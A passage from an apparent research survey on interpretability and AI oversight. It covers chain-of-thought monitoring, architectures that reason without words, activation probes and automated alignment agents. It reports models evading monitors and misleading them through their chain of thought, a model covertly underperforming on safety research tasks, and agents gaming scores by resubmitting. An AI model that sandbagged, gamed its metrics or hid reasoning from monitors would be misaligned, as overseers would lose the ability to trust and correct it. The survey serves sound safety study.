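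The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought as they get better at predicting text, and that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase their control over what they write in the chain of thought. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, evades monitoring better in some tests. A chain of thought can also mislead a monitor even when it looks honest. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an AISI simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra, acting as the monitor, missed 19% of GPT-6 Astra's violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it could also read the full chain of thought. OpenAI didn't publish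 the number of cases or explain the result, and other studies have found that reading the chain of thought helps monitors.

Changes in architecture could go further. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future …*, reported that part of Astra uses *recurrent depth*. An ordinary transformer passes each token through its layers once, but a model with recurrent depth runs some layers several times on their own output before it writes anything, so it can do more reasoning without words. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had limited the method to keep the reasoning legible, and OpenAI doesn't think it explains Astra's increased control. Several critics worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and taking it further. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way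 to estimate how much step-by-step reasoning an architecture allows a model to do without writing it down, so that companies can disclose the estimate.

Tools that read activations may be less affected by this change. Commenters on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* argued that looped models could even be easier to interpret, because the output of every loop has to stay close to something the model could output as words. *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a 30-hour project by flowshu, tried the logit lens on a small looped model and sometimes found that its answer improved from one loop to the next. This is very little evidence, but it's encouraging that a tool from before reasoning models worked at all.

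These results make interpretability's traditional subject, the single forward pass, more relevant again. Google DeepMind's team had pointed out that explaining one pass reveals little if the important reasoning happens in the chain of thought, but this objection weakens as models become able to do more in one pass. OpenAI is now investigating activation monitoring as an alternative, which could be as simple as using a probe. Developers would have to be careful with it, since training a model against an internal signal can make the signal unreliable. They also could no longer easily check a probe's output against what the model wrote, as they can today.

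### What automated researchers can do

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how much alignment research AI agents can already do. In this Anthropic study, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix one fault, such as sycophancy or deception, in a small open model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. After another model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents shared their scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

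For each of three to five benchmarks, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(score − baseline) / (best possible score − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model or significantly reduce the target model's general abilities.

The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their top methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and on those seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. The researchers had up to eight hours for an idea and could not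 revise it after seeing results, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But running that many attempts is cheap, because an agent costs about $4 an hour.

In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early Opus 4.8 scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had been optimising for this audit, so the trained model may do worse elsewhere.

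The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model hoping for a higher score by chance. None of these attempts became a reported result.

The study tested training methods, but the agents also used interpretability. To defend against jailbreaks, they combined ordinary fine-tuning with edits to a direction that controls refusals, which researchers including Nanda had identified in 2024. Starting the agents from a particular human idea didn't help them, but removing their survey of earlier research seemed to hurt. In single runs on sycophancy, the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7% without the survey. So the agents seem to benefit from earlier human research, even if they may not need a person to suggest the next experiment.

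### Work without a clear score

Chen and colleagues chose faults that public benchmarks can measure. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish *crisp* tasks like this from *fuzzy* ones, which have no clear criteria for success. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because agents trained on that judgement will make mistakes that people don't notice. Such tasks include deciding what a result on today's models implies about a future one, and combining evidence. For example, three audits that each miss a flaw 20% of the time will all miss it only 0.8% of the time if their errors are independent, but up to 20% of the time if they share a blind spot, as agents built on the same model may well do.

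Agents will probably take over the crisp tasks first, but not all of these are applied research. Improving a score on a proxy task is crisp, but deciding whether the proxy still tracks the North Star is fuzzy. Finding the smallest circuit that reaches a given loss is also crisp, so agents could do a lot of ambitious work on small models. Gao's strictest metrics wouldn't help agents yet, because every method scores zero on them.

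If so, people should spend less time tuning methods and more time deciding what to measure, looking for faults that have no benchmark, and judging what the results mean. Fundamental research also gains a new role, because a good definition of an explanation becomes much more valuable once thousands of agents can search for explanations that meet it. But it becomes risky to spend years on something that an agent may do in a week in 2028.

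Agents may also do worse work on safety than on other subjects. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes an OpenAI study in which Astra met about 10% of hidden criteria on coding tasks presented as safety research and about 16% on matched tasks presented as capabilities research. In most of the real sessions where OpenAI had noticed the problem, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to do badly. Marcus Williams of OpenAI saw no evidence of a strategy and suggested that the model finds the tasks suspicious but doesn't want to refuse openly. This would make a good proxy task for interpretability, because the behaviour occurs in a real model, can be measured, and usually can't be explained by reading the chain of thought.

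In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez proposes automating interpretability. His eight research questions together describe a system for experts who know nothing about neural networks. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis would ask the model why it made that diagnosis. An agent would form a hypothesis about the model's internals, test it, and explain the result in medical terms. If the doctor found a mistake, the agent would locate its source, choose an edit, change the model permanently and check for side effects. Barez would judge explanations by whether they help experts catch errors, a sensible standard that Orgad's group shares.

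It is a plan, not a working system, and some of its steps look difficult. Hase's results on fact editing suggest that locating a fact in a model doesn't reliably show where to edit it. AuditBench found that agents often fail to use good evidence from their tools. Permanent edits also require the expert to be right. In one of Barez's examples, a model diagnoses a lung infection in a patient with a cough and breathlessness after a long flight, and the system treats jet lag as the more probable answer. Breathlessness after a long flight can be a sign of a blood clot in the lungs, so this correction could make the model more dangerous for later patients.

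### The next researcher

Someone could believe that fundamental research is far more valuable on average than pragmatic work and still advise a new researcher to do pragmatic work, because the value of one more researcher also depends on how many people already work in each area. Suppose that the value of an area grows with the logarithm of the number of people in it. With n people, the next one adds about a/n, where a measures how promising the area is. If fundamental work were three times as promising as pragmatic work, the best division of 100 researchers would be 75 in fundamental work and 25 in pragmatic work. If 90 already did fundamental work and 10 did pragmatic work, the next person would add 3/90 in fundamental work and 1/10 in pragmatic work, or three times as much in pragmatic work.

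Google DeepMind's advice to the next researcher depends on an argument of this kind. But the team's view that the field has too much curiosity-driven work is only an impression, and the team is even less sure about ambitious reverse-engineering. Working out the right division of effort would require knowing how many people work in each area and estimating how quickly returns diminish.

The main groups already do several kinds of work.

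| Group | Work aimed at understanding | Work aimed at a task |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Exploratory studies, such as the one on reasoning training | Proxy tasks for future models; misuse probes for Gemini |
| OpenAI | Weight-sparse transformers | Chain-of-thought monitoring; early work on activation monitoring |
| Anthropic | Attribution graphs; the workspace study | Audits before release; misuse probes; automated alignment researchers |
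| Academic groups | Bau's research on how models think | Orgad and colleagues' push for actionable results; Barez's agenda |

Few headcounts are public. Lindsey's team at Anthropic had five people when Google DeepMind described it in late 2025, so moving one person would have changed a fifth of its effort. Funding is also hard to assign to one kind of research. The MATS programme has supported both the focused project on concept ablation and the open-ended one on the assistant persona.

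Differences in access give groups some reason to specialise. Company teams can study new models and their training data before anyone else, which makes them well suited to audits and monitoring. Academics can study general questions on public models, and they are under less pressure to help with the next release. Google DeepMind's team thinks its approach also suits people outside the companies, because simple methods need less computation.

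A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* was glad that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were betting on different approaches, as long as both kept publishing. The case for dividing the work depends on everyone being able to use the results, and a company can't build on a discovery that its competitor keeps secret.
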